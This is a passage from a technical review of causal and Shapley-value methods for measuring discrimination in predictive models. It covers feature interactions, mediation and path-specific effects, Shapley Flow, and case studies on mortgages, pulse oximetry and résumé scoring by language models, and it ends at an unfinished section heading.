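But interventional averages cannot help if the model has learned the spurious association. Suppose the university trains a model on sex and the course, without the school record. It will predict 0.7 for women who took the course and 0.5 for men. An interventional average then correctly shows that sex affects the predictions, but the committee did not favour women, since it considered only school records. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in their diabetes example, where interventional averages of the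 model's predictions still gave a large breakfast a negative share because the trained model used breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

The association can also arise from how the data were selected, before the auditor sees them. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) describes a hypothetical hiring system whose training data come mainly from labour union records. Candidates' political beliefs and whether they got the job both influence how active they are in the union. The records therefore contain fewer successful liberals than successful conservatives, and a simple comparison suggests discrimination against liberals. Changing the order of the features cannot correct this, because the selection has already determined who is in the data, so the auditor has to find out how the records were collected.

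### Interactions between features

So far, features have mostly shared information, so the later one added less. Two features can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Kelen and colleagues call this a complex interaction, and whichever feature comes last receives the attribution for the extra information.

The extreme case is the exclusive-or function, for which Heskes and colleagues found that the distal order gives the first feature no credit. Suppose that men and women choose the two departments equally often, and that a model admits men to department 1 and women to department 2 and refuses everyone else. The prediction for an admitted man is 0.5 above the average, but neither his sex nor his department changes the average on its own. The distal order therefore gives sex zero and department 0.5, while the proximate order does the reverse. The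 proximate test correctly reports discrimination here, and the distal share misses it completely. But the 0.5 comes from the combination of sex and department, and both are equally necessary.

Kelen and colleagues show that less extreme interactions have a similar effect. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal variables, with $X_1$ revealed first.

| Outcome | Variance credited to $X_1$ | Variance credited to $X_2$ |
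|---|---|---|
| $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$ | 32 | 96 |
| $X_1 X_2$ | 0 | 1 |

The two features play identical roles in both formulas. The difference comes entirely from the order.

Data on violent crime in 2,215 American communities provide a real example. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58 percent of the variance in crime rates, and the share of males who had never married explained 9.22 percent. Together they explained 22.70 percent, although one would expect two strongly correlated variables to explain less than the 16.8 percent that their separate figures add up to. Age is therefore credited with 7.58 percent if it is added first and 13.48 percent if it is added second. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set was a tenth of the data, about 220 communities.

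The remedy that Kelen and colleagues propose is to use generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature:

$$f = f_0 + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_n(X_n).$$

In an additive model of the crime data, the same two features together explained 10.83 percent. Age accounts for only 1.61 percent if it comes second, as expected of a feature that mostly repeats information from the first.

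They prove two results about the best additive model. If two features are independent, each gets the same credit in either order. More generally, let $F_X$ and $F_Y$ be the parts of the model that depend on two groups of features. The variance that the groups explain together exceeds the sum of what they explain separately by at most

$$-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_X, F_Y).$$

If the two parts tend to rise and fall together, this is negative, and the later group gets less than it would alone. In model 2, for example, men get a bonus and mostly choose the easier department, so the covariance is positive.

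If the covariance is negative, the guarantee fails. Kelen and colleagues illustrate this with two features that contain the same large noise term with opposite signs, so that only their sum is informative. They call the example quite unnatural and found nothing like it in their data. Negative covariance is more plausible in fairness work. The model that penalises men by 0.24 to offset their choice of department is additive, and its two parts have a negative covariance. Sex by itself explains none of the variance in the model's predictions, but when added after department it explains about 0.009, more than a third of the total.

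Additive models can also be less accurate. For the crime data, the additive model left 41 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 38 percent for an unrestricted model. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83 percent unexplained and the unrestricted model 63 percent. Allowing interactions within groups of related features closed most of the gap for the crime data. When a model predicts probabilities, Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because an additive model rarely fits probabilities well.

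This remedy is better suited to a developer, who can choose the model, than to an auditor, who has to examine an existing one. An auditor could fit an additive approximation to the model's predictions and treat the remainder as interaction. Kelen and colleagues report a remainder of about 5 percent of the variance explained for data from a mobile network. For the exclusive-or admissions model, however, the remainder would be all of the variance, because the best additive approximation predicts 0.5 for everyone. That approximation attributes nothing to sex, although the model decides by sex in both departments. The auditor therefore also has to report the remainder and check whether it involves sex.

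The causal direction between the features and the outcome matters too. Martin and Haufe rewrite asymmetric Shapley values so that they explain the outcome itself, and compare two chains:

$$X \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \rightarrow M \rightarrow X.$$

In the left-hand chain, the distal order reveals $X$ first and credits it with all the information it carries about $Y$. In the right-hand chain, the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The distal order then reveals $M$ first, and $X$ gets zero credit because it adds nothing once $M$ is known, even though it can be as informative about $Y$ as in the left-hand chain. This is unlikely to affect sex or race, which usually precede the outcome, but it could make another feature look irrelevant when it is only a later consequence of the outcome.

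### What the observed data cannot determine

Frye and colleagues call their test unambiguous. That is true of the calculation once the analyst has chosen the sensitive attributes and the resolving variables, but it cannot be true of the verdict on discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based only on the observed data and the predictions can always detect unresolved discrimination. Their theorem covers both the best possible predictor and the best one that satisfies equalized odds.

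The two situations in the proof show how this can happen. Let the sensitive attribute $A$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before, and let $N(\mu, 1)$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The resolving variable is $X_1$.

| | Prediction based on the resolving variable | Prediction based on the sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $N(A+1, 1)$ with probability $\sigma(2A)$, otherwise $N(A-1, 1)$ | $A + X_2$ |
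| $X_2$ | $X_1 - A$ | $N(Y, 1)$ |
| Outcome $Y$ | 1 with probability $\sigma(2X_1)$, otherwise −1 | 1 with probability $\sigma(2A)$, otherwise −1 |
| Prediction | $X_1$ | $A + X_2$ |

Everything an observer could record has the same distribution in both columns. In the right-hand column, $X_1$ is the sum of $A$, $Y$ and normal noise. Since $Y$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(2A)$ and −1 otherwise, $X_1$ has the mixed distribution given on the left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $Y = 1$, given $A$ and $X_2$, is $\sigma(2(A + X_2))$, which equals $\sigma(2X_1)$. In both columns, $X_2$ equals $X_1 - A$ and the prediction equals $X_1$, so their distributions match too.

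On the left, the sensitive attribute influences the prediction only through the resolving variable, so there is no unresolved discrimination. On the right, the prediction uses the sensitive attribute directly. The proximate test gives the sensitive attribute a value of zero in both cases. Any other test based on the same data would also give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

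The example depends on a coincidence. In the right-hand column, the sensitive attribute influences the outcome, yet the two are unrelated once $X_1$ is known, because the numbers were chosen to make this happen. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Under this assumption, the pattern of independences in the data would distinguish these two graphs. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, the designer of the model that offsets men's choice of department chose the penalty to make sex and the average prediction unrelated. Even with faithfulness, the data may not determine the direction of some arrows.

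A better defence is that auditors can sometimes run the model instead of only observing its predictions. In the right-hand column, changing the sensitive attribute $A$ while keeping $X_2$ fixed would change the prediction, so a marginal average would detect the direct use of $A$. An interventional average would too, because setting $X_1$ does not affect a prediction computed from $A$ and $X_2$.

However, running the model does not show why its inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses only neighbourhood, which is correlated with religion. If religion influences where people live, and nobody has accepted neighbourhood as a resolving variable, the model has unresolved discrimination. But if religion and neighbourhood both depend only on where people's families come from, the model has no unresolved discrimination, because no directed path leads from religion to the prediction. The model and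 the data can be identical in the two cases, and the test then gives religion the same value in both. To tell the cases apart, we need to know why people live where they do.

Even the correct causal graph is not enough to test for counterfactual fairness. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves this with two processes that share a graph and produce the same data. A lottery with ten equally likely tickets can illustrate the problem. Suppose one committee admits men who draw tickets 1 to 5 and women who draw 1 to 4, while another admits men who draw 1 to 5 and women who draw 7 to 10. If the records omit the ticket numbers, the committees look the same, since both admit 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. But the share of applicants who would have received a different decision as a member of the other sex is one in ten at the first committee and nine in ten at the second.

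## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects as an alternative measure

Attribution compares one applicant's prediction with the average for all applicants. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, compares the results the same applicants would get as men and as women, and divides the difference among the causal paths. It can therefore measure how many points of an admissions gap pass through department choice.

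Let $Y(m,d)$ be the prediction or decision an applicant would get if someone set the applicant's sex to $m$ and department to $d$, where $m$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Let $D(m)$ be the department the applicant would choose as a person of sex $m$. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, gives definitions that take this form for a change from woman to man:

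$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect:}\quad & E[Y(1,D(1))] - E[Y(0,D(0))],\\
\text{natural direct effect:}\quad & E[Y(1,D(0))] - E[Y(0,D(0))],\\
\text{natural indirect effect:}\quad & E[Y(0,D(1))] - E[Y(0,D(0))].
\end{aligned}$$

For the direct effect, everyone's sex changes from female to male, but they all apply to the department they would have chosen as women. For the indirect effect, everyone remains a woman but applies to the department she would have chosen as a man. These effects are called "natural" because each person's department is one they would have chosen themselves, as a woman or as a man. For a controlled direct effect, everyone is assigned to the same department and only their sex changes.

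Model 2 predicts $0.2 + 0.4D + 0.1M$, and 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women choose department 1. The direct effect is the bonus of 0.10. The indirect effect is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24, and the total is 0.62 − 0.28 = 0.34. These are larger than the values that attribution gives to sex:

| Value of sex under model 2 | Man, department 1 | Woman, department 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
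| Distal | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| Proximate, conditional average | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Proximate, interventional average | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Each attribution value is a distance from an average that includes both sexes, so it covers only part of the distance between a man and a woman. For this reason, the direct and indirect parts of the man's causal Shapley value in the distal order, 0.05 and 0.12, are half the natural effects. The differences in the last column equal the total effect and the direct effect. This agreement depends on model 2 being additive.

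### Effects that depend on the starting point

Suppose that men get the bonus only in department 1, so the model is $0.2 + 0.4D + 0.1MD$. Few women choose department 1, so treating women as men without changing their choice of department would rarely give them the bonus. The bonus would apply more often if we used men's choices instead.

| Change | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
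|---|---|---|---|
| From woman to man | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| From man to woman | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.32 |

The direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total effect. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 0.02 − (−0.30) = 0.32. In linear models, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the two effects add up to the total. Many later papers define the indirect effect as $E[Y(1,D(1))] - E[Y(1,D(0))]$, which is 0.30 here and makes the two effects add up to the total in every model. That definition counts the combined influence of the bonus and men's preference for department 1 as indirect.

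In Berkeley's six largest departments, the direct effect of sex on admission depends heavily on which sex is the starting point. This calculation assumes that the difference between men's and women's admission rates within a department is caused by sex. If each department had admitted women at the men's rate, the women's overall rate would have stayed at about 30 percent, so the direct effect of changing from woman to man is roughly zero. If each department had admitted men at the women's rate, the men's overall rate would have risen by about 7 points. Most of this rise comes from department A, where women had a much higher admission rate than men but made up few of the applicants. An auditor who reports one direct effect should therefore also report the other.

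### Several mediators

With more than one mediator, the indirect effect can combine influences that people accept with ones they don't. A path-specific effect measures the influence along a chosen set of paths. Pearl defines it by switching off the other paths, so that arrows in the chosen set transmit the new value of sex and all other arrows transmit what they would have transmitted under the old value.

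Suppose the university replaces the bonus for men with an interview score $X$, which depends on both department and sex:

$$X = 0.5\,D + 0.5\,M + \text{noise}, \qquad\qquad f_4 = 0.2 + 0.3\,D + 0.2\,X.$$

In a linear model, the effect along each path is the product of the effects along its arrows. Being a man rather than a woman raises the chance of choosing department 1 by 0.6.

| Path | Effect of being a man |
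|---|---|
| sex → department → prediction | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| sex → department → interview → prediction | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| sex → interview → prediction | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

The total is 0.34, as in model 2, but now all of it is indirect. If department is the only resolving variable, 0.10 is unresolved discrimination. In symbols, with $Y(m,d,x)$ now also depending on the interview score, this part is

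$$E\big[Y(0,\,D(0),\,X(1,D(0)))\big] - E\big[Y(0,\,D(0),\,X(0,D(0)))\big].$$

Only the interviewers respond to the change of sex.

The effects along some sets of paths are difficult to estimate. To isolate the first path in the table, we would need $Y(0, D(1), X(0,D(0)))$, in which the model receives the department an applicant would choose as a man and the interviewers see the one the same applicant would choose as a woman. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness. Records show how often men and women choose each department, but not which departments the same person would choose as a man and as a woman, so the effect cannot be estimated without a further assumption, such as the linear equations used here. Combining the two paths through department avoids this problem, and their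 joint effect is 0.24.

### Estimating the effects from records

If no common causes need adjusting for, the direct effect of changing from woman to man is

$$\sum_d \big\{E[Y \mid \text{man}, d] - E[Y \mid \text{woman}, d]\big\}\,P(d \mid \text{woman}).$$

This is the average gap within departments, weighted by where women apply, which is how the Berkeley figures above were obtained. Interpreting it as a causal effect requires several conditions, apart from measurements that are accurate:

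- No unmeasured cause affects both sex and department choice, or both sex and the decision.
- No unmeasured cause affects both department choice and the decision.
- The analyst has adjusted for the measured common causes of department choice and the decision, and sex does not influence any of them.
- Both men and women apply to the departments being compared.

The second condition is usually the hardest to defend. Even assigning the cause at random would not guarantee it, because the mediator would still be each person's own choice. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead some patients to take aspirin. To find the natural direct effect without further assumptions, researchers would have to observe how much aspirin each patient takes with the drug and without it.

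In the earlier example of the preparatory course, all men took the course, women took it only if they had a good school record, and the predictions depended only on the record. Sex had no effect on the predictions along any path, but the formula produces two nonzero effects if the record is missing from the data. Women on the course have an average prediction of 0.7 and men 0.5, so the formula, with men as the baseline, gives women a direct advantage of 0.2. The total effect is zero, so the indirect effect comes out as −0.2.

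One way to deal with hidden causes is to calculate how much they could change the result. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects, given an assumed limit on the strength of hidden causes. Its example is a model that predicts prison sentences without data on a defendant's housing or family background. The bounds allow for hidden causes that the sensitive attribute shares with the outcome, with the mediators, or with other covariates. They do not allow for a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome, so they would not answer Kruskal's objection that residence might affect both department choice and admission at Berkeley.

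Even if all the conditions hold, "direct" only means that the influence bypasses the mediators in the analysis. In census income data, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between men and women and a direct effect of about 16. The direct effect includes every influence of sex that does not pass through the recorded mediators, so it is not an estimate of employer discrimination.

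### When the model can be run

Knowing the model removes the main difficulty in measuring a direct effect, because the prediction depends only on the inputs and no hidden cause can affect it once they are fixed. An auditor can find the direct effect among women by changing the "sex" entry in each woman's record, running the model again and averaging the changes in the prediction. Each record already contains the department the woman chose as a woman, and the auditor needs no causal graph. However, the model's predictions may be arbitrary for combinations of inputs absent from its training data.

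Measuring the indirect effect still requires an assumption about the world, because the auditor has to know which departments women would have applied to if they had been men. If sex and department choice have no common cause, the auditor can infer this from the departments men chose. With several mediators, the auditor also has to know which ones influence the others.

Like the proximate test, these effects fail to detect induced discrimination. The university trained model 3 without sex as an input, so the direct effect is zero, and the indirect effect includes what remains of the old bonus for men.

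In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied path-specific effects to language models that score résumés. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using American population statistics to keep realistic relationships between gender, race, age, education, experience, names and addresses. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit to a job description. The researchers divided the indirect effect into a part that passes through education and experience and a part that passes through names and addresses, and drew on employment law to label the two parts. These mediators may influence each other, so the researchers averaged over the two orders in which they could change them.

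They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and sensitive attribute. In 6 of them, the direct and indirect effects cancelled, leaving a total effect close to zero. In 53, both parts of the indirect effect were statistically significant. They also reported a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state gender or race and had no photograph.

That last result is probably mislabeled as direct. The researchers wrote the résumés by fixed rules, so without a photograph, gender could affect the model only through the name, address, education and experience. The estimates sorted first names into coarse groups, such as typically male, typically female and neutral, with a threshold of 75 percent for the first two. If a model responds to differences between names within a group, the method counts that response as direct. The finding still suggests that models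 respond to signs of gender and race, as Yu and colleagues say, but the influence probably passes through a proxy. Running the models again with only the name changed on each résumé would be a good way to check this.

### Mortgage applications in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, working paper, March 2026) studies lenders' decisions, which nobody can rerun with different inputs. It uses public records of 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders refused 9.5 percent of the white applicants and 17.0 percent of the Black applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The analysis treats debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score as mediators, and adjusts for the neighbourhood's income level and minority population.

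Rajamanickam estimated interventional effects instead of natural ones. For the direct effect, this means giving each applicant a financial profile drawn at random from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods, and then comparing the chance of refusal for a Black and a white applicant with that profile. This avoids having to know what finances a particular person would have had as a member of another race. The estimates came from a sample of 30,000 applications:

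| Effect on the refusal rate | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | not given |
| – through credit score | 1.6 | not given |
| – through income | 1.4 | not given |
| – through loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 | not given |

About 77 percent of the estimated total therefore passes through applicants' finances. Rajamanickam describes the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, and says the method works even when unmeasured causes affect both the mediators and the lender's decision. The study's causal graph includes such causes, for example inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment.

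The proof does not support this. It assumes that, among people in similar neighbourhoods, race is unrelated to the decision each person would get with a given race and financial profile. It then replaces

$$E[Y(a,m) \mid A=a, W=w] \quad\text{with}\quad E[Y \mid A=a, M=m, W=w],$$

where, in the study's notation, $A$ is race, $M$ the financial profile and $W$ the neighbourhood. The left-hand side covers everyone of that race in such a neighbourhood. The right-hand side covers only those who actually have the profile $m$. The two are equal if nothing unmeasured affects both the profile and the decision, which is the assumption that the method claims to do without. The preparatory course is a counterexample. It satisfies all the stated conditions and has no direct effect, but the study's formula gives 0.2. Using interventional effects avoids the need to know two choices by the same person, but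 it does not remove this kind of hidden cause.

The 1.9-point estimate could therefore be too high or too low, so the study has not shown that it is a lower bound. The estimate is also fragile, because its interval almost reaches zero and Rajamanickam calculates that a hidden cause associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68 could explain the whole direct effect.

Another problem is that the public data do not contain credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate if the lender approved the loan, and from the lender's stated reason for refusal if it did not. The scores are supposed to be a cause of the decision, but they were partly derived from it, so they could be associated with refusals even if lenders had never looked at a credit score. And if lenders charged Black borrowers higher rates than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the method would give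 the Black borrowers lower scores, and the analysis could count discrimination as an effect of credit. Because the inaccuracy depends on the outcome, it is not ordinary measurement error, although Rajamanickam treats it as such and concludes that it probably shrinks the indirect effect.

The study also trained a model to predict refusals and computed SHAP values, which attributed only 0.8 points to race. Rajamanickam explains that the mediators' values include the indirect effect. This explains why the figure for race is below the total effect of 7.9 points, but not why it is below the direct effect of 1.9, which also excludes the mediators. The way the values are averaged could explain the difference. If being Black added exactly 1.9 points to every applicant's predicted chance of refusal, the marginal SHAP value of race would be about 1.8 points for Black applicants and −0.14 for white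 applicants. The average absolute value across all applicants would be less than 0.3 points, because so few applicants are Black.

Like Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's census example, the comparison illustrates that race can have a small SHAP value even when the gap between groups is large. This holds whether or not the split between 1.9 and 6.1 is right.

### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

A path-specific effect is most useful when discrimination is suspected at a specific place in the causal graph. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to give readings that are too high for patients with dark skin, so a doctor may not notice that such a patient needs help with breathing. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how these errors affect the use of mechanical ventilators.

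They used records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States, in a database called eICU, and 4,897 from a Boston hospital, in a database called MIMIC-IV. They divided the mediators between race and ventilation into two groups. The oximetry group $V$ contained the oximeter reading, the more accurate measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between them. The other group $W$ contained laboratory results and vital signs. With $x_1$ for Black and $x_0$ for white, the effect of interest was

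$$E[Y_{x_1}] - E\big[Y_{x_1,\,V_{x_0,\,W_{x_1}}}\big].$$

In the second term, everything is as it would be for Black patients except the oximetry values, which are those that white patients with the same other measurements would have.

| Effect through the oximetry variables | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated (points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
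| Length of ventilation (hours) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The oximetry variables thus had little effect on whether Black patients received ventilation, but they increased how long those patients stayed on it. When Zhang and colleagues left out the other mediators, as some earlier research had done, the disparity could appear larger or reverse.

The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues note that their estimates would be wrong if the two groups of mediators had a hidden common cause. This seems a serious possibility, because an unrecorded lung condition could affect both blood oxygen and breathing rate. The oximetry group also includes the patient's true oxygen level, so the 7.4-hour effect combines device error with real differences in health. The researchers included the true level because they regard it as part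 of how the device's error arises.

### Average effects and harm to individuals

All the effects so far are averages, and an average of zero can conceal discrimination in both directions. Nabi and Benkeser give a formula for the most accurate predictor whose effect along a chosen set of unfair paths is zero. It makes the largest changes for uncommon kinds of people, where a change does the most to remove the average effect for the least loss of accuracy. Applied to model 2, with the direct path as the unfair one, the formula gives:

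| Applicant | Model 2 | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man, department 1 | 0.700 | 0.694 |
| Woman, department 1 | 0.600 | 0.624 |
| Man, department 2 | 0.300 | 0.206 |
| Woman, department 2 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

The average direct effect, weighted by the share of women applying to each department, is now zero. But the model still favours men by about 7 points in department 1 and now favours women by about 2 points in department 2. The averaging method of Grabowicz and colleagues, which predicts 0.25 + 0.40*D*, removes the gap in both departments but changes the predictions slightly more. A developer who wants equal treatment within departments should therefore require it in each one instead of relying on the average.

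Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, replace average effects with the share of people who are worse off. They write about treatments and policies, but the definitions carry over to being a woman rather than a man:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct harm:}\quad & P\{Y(0,D(1)) < Y(1,D(1))\},\\
\text{indirect harm:}\quad & P\{Y(0,D(0)) < Y(0,D(1))\},\\
\text{total harm:}\quad & P\{Y(0,D(0)) < Y(1,D(1))\}.
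\end{aligned}$$

The shares of the population harmed directly and indirectly do not add up to the share harmed in total. In an example by Yan and colleagues, the direct path harms half of the population and the indirect path offsets that harm, while for the other half the roles are reversed. Direct and indirect harm are then both 50 percent, and total harm is zero.

Data can usually only set limits on the shares, because nobody observes the same person in both conditions. In the earlier lottery example, both committees admitted 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. From these rates alone, the share of applicants whom a committee would admit as men and refuse as women must lie between 10 and 50 percent. One committee is at the lower limit and the other at the upper. Yan and colleagues derive such limits for direct and indirect harm, and narrow them by calculating them separately for people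 with similar characteristics before averaging. They still have to assume that no unmeasured cause affects both the mediator and the outcome.

In their simulations, the average direct effect was positive, but the direct path harmed 41 percent of people. The indirect path harmed 22 percent, as did both paths combined. With samples of 5,000, their estimator was in most cases closer to the correct limits than a simpler method that inserts estimated distributions into the formulas.

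Yan and colleagues also analysed the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which used a lottery to offer poor families housing vouchers for moving to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier research had found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues took exposure to neighbourhood poverty as the mediator and a psychological distress score as the outcome. They estimated that the offer harmed between 32 and 46 percent of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, or at least 27 percent after allowing for sampling error. The estimated range for harm through neighbourhood poverty was 4 to 94 percent, which is too wide to be informative. The lottery decided who received an offer but not where people then lived, so an unmeasured cause of both neighbourhood and distress could make these figures wrong.

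An auditor can measure direct harm in a known model without such limits by running the model on each record with the sex changed. Under model 2, every applicant would have a lower prediction as a woman than as a man in the same department. Indirect harm still depends on which department each applicant would choose as the other sex, which nobody observes. Since 80 percent of applicants would choose department 1 as men and 20 percent would choose it as women, between 60 and 80 percent would lose the advantage of department 1 by being women.

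## Giving credit to edges and paths instead of features

Under model 1, the man who applied to department 1 has a prediction 0.20 above the average. His department accounts for all of this difference, and his sex accounts for 0.12 of it, because men tend to choose that department. These add up to 0.32, but the efficiency axiom requires the attributions to add up to 0.20. A method that gives each feature one number therefore has to subtract 0.12. Distal attribution subtracts it from department, proximate attribution subtracts it from sex, and equal weighting subtracts half from each.

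*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids the choice by giving credit to the edges (arrows) of the causal graph. The 0.12 then appears on the edge from sex to department and again as part of the 0.20 on the edge from department to the prediction. This isn't double counting, because the two edges are consecutive steps on the same path.

### Shapley Flow

The method compares a person with a background person, or with the average over many. At the start, every feature has its background value. Each edge carries the current value of a cause to its effect. Until that value arrives, the effect is still computed from the cause's background value.

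Testing one edge at a time would not work. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is 1, and both are 1 for the person but 0 in the background. Cutting either edge alone changes nothing, so both would get zero. Wang and colleagues therefore average over many orders of sending the messages:

1. Start at a root cause and send the person's actual value along one of its edges.
2. Recompute the feature at the other end and pass its new value on at once, edge by edge, until the message reaches the prediction.
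3. Credit the change in the prediction to every edge on the route.
4. Go back to the last feature that still has unused edges and repeat, until every message has arrived.
5. Average over all the orders in which each feature could use its outgoing edges.

A feature usually has causes that nobody recorded, and the method adds a separate root cause to stand for them. For the man in department 1, treat department choice as $0.2 + 0.6M$ plus a residual. His sex raises the expected value of $D$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and the residual raises it to 1. Under model 2 the edges get:

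| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| sex → department | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| other causes → department | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| department → prediction | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| sex → prediction | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

An explanation boundary is a cut through the graph, with the root causes on one side and the prediction on the other. Everything on the prediction's side counts as "the model". If the cut is just before the prediction, it crosses the edges from department and sex, whose credits of 0.20 and 0.05 are the marginal shares. If the cut is just after the root causes, it crosses two edges from sex, with a total credit of 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, and the edges from the other causes, with 0.08. These totals are the distal shares. No cut gives the 0.02 that sex gets from proximate attribution with conditional averages, because that figure depends on inferring sex from department, and the graph has no arrow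 from department to sex.

Wang and colleagues require the credits on every boundary to add up to the same total, here 0.25. They also require boundary consistency, which means that an edge crossing two boundaries, like the edge from sex to the prediction, gets the same credit at both. Together with linearity and a rule that an edge gets no credit if it never changes the output, these conditions allow only the procedure above. Each message therefore has to reach the prediction before the next one starts, as it must if everything beyond a boundary is a black box.

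Giving credit to edges solves the problem of shared credit along a path, but not the problem of interactions. In the exclusive-or model, which admits men to one department and women to the other, the edges from sex and department would each get 0.25 of the 0.5, although neither has any effect alone.

### Results on health and income data

The first check used linear models, where the researchers could calculate the direct and indirect effects of every feature. On data from an American health and nutrition survey of 9,932 people, marginal attribution had no error for direct effects and an average error of 0.8 for indirect ones. Distal attribution had errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. Shapley Flow had no error for either, but this is weak evidence of how it would do in practice, because the correct answers came from the same graph and equations that it used.

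A model of 100 decision trees predicted the risk of death, on a logarithmic scale, from 18 measurements. One comparison was between a white 42-year-old and a Black 35-year-old. The marginal share of race was −0.06 and the distal share was −0.24, so most of the influence of race passed through other measurements, including blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. A reader who saw only the marginal share might conclude that race hardly mattered.

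Conditional averages with equal weighting did worse. They gave age a share of −0.38, as if being older protected people, while the marginal and distal shares were 0.23 and 0.30. The share was negative because other measurements, such as magnesium, had suggested an even older person, so revealing the true age lowered the predicted risk.

For the census income data, Wang and colleagues averaged the credits over 1,000 people and found that the direct and indirect influences of sex had opposite signs. The distal share of sex was about zero, whereas Frye and colleagues had found it to be the largest among the 12 features. The choice of background probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues compared everyone with a single person, a 39-year-old man in their individual cases, and comparing a man with a man gives sex no credit.

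### Dividing a gap between groups among features

An auditor usually wants to explain the gap between two groups rather than one prediction. The simplest method comes from Lundberg and appears in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the software's documentation. Since each person's shares add up to the prediction minus a constant, the differences between the groups' average shares add up to the gap. If $A$ is the sensitive attribute, feature $i$ gets

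$$\Phi(i) = E[\phi(i) \mid A = 1] - E[\phi(i) \mid A = 0].$$

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, get a similar division with a different method. They replace the prediction $f(x)$ with $f(x)\,(-1)^a / p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of people in group $a$. The average of this quantity over everyone is the gap between the two groups' average predictions, so its Shapley values divide that gap.

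Which feature gets the gap still depends on the order and the type of average. For model 2, where men are 0.34 ahead, the formula gives:

| Attribution | Sex | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Distal, conditional | 0.34 | 0 |
| Proximate, conditional | 0.064 | 0.276 |

The marginal figures match the direct and indirect effects because model 2 is additive. The proximate figure for department, 0.276, equals the whole gap under model 3, which the university trained without sex as a feature.

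Mougan and colleagues point out that the method compares only averages. In their counterexample, two groups have the same average prediction but one has twice the spread, and the method would give every feature zero credit.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a significance test for each feature's contribution. They keep the two groups' contributions separate because the same difference between them can call for different remedies. If income raises acceptance for both sexes but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap but leaves both sexes worse off. But if marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role helps women. In the census income data, most of the five attribution rules they tried showed that age and working hours penalised women and that marital status penalised men.

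Their method uses no causal graph, so it does not distinguish features that sex can influence, such as working hours, from those it cannot, such as age. The contribution of age must come from something other than an effect of sex on age, such as differences in which men and women are in the data, or in how the model treats age for each sex.

### Dividing a gap among paths

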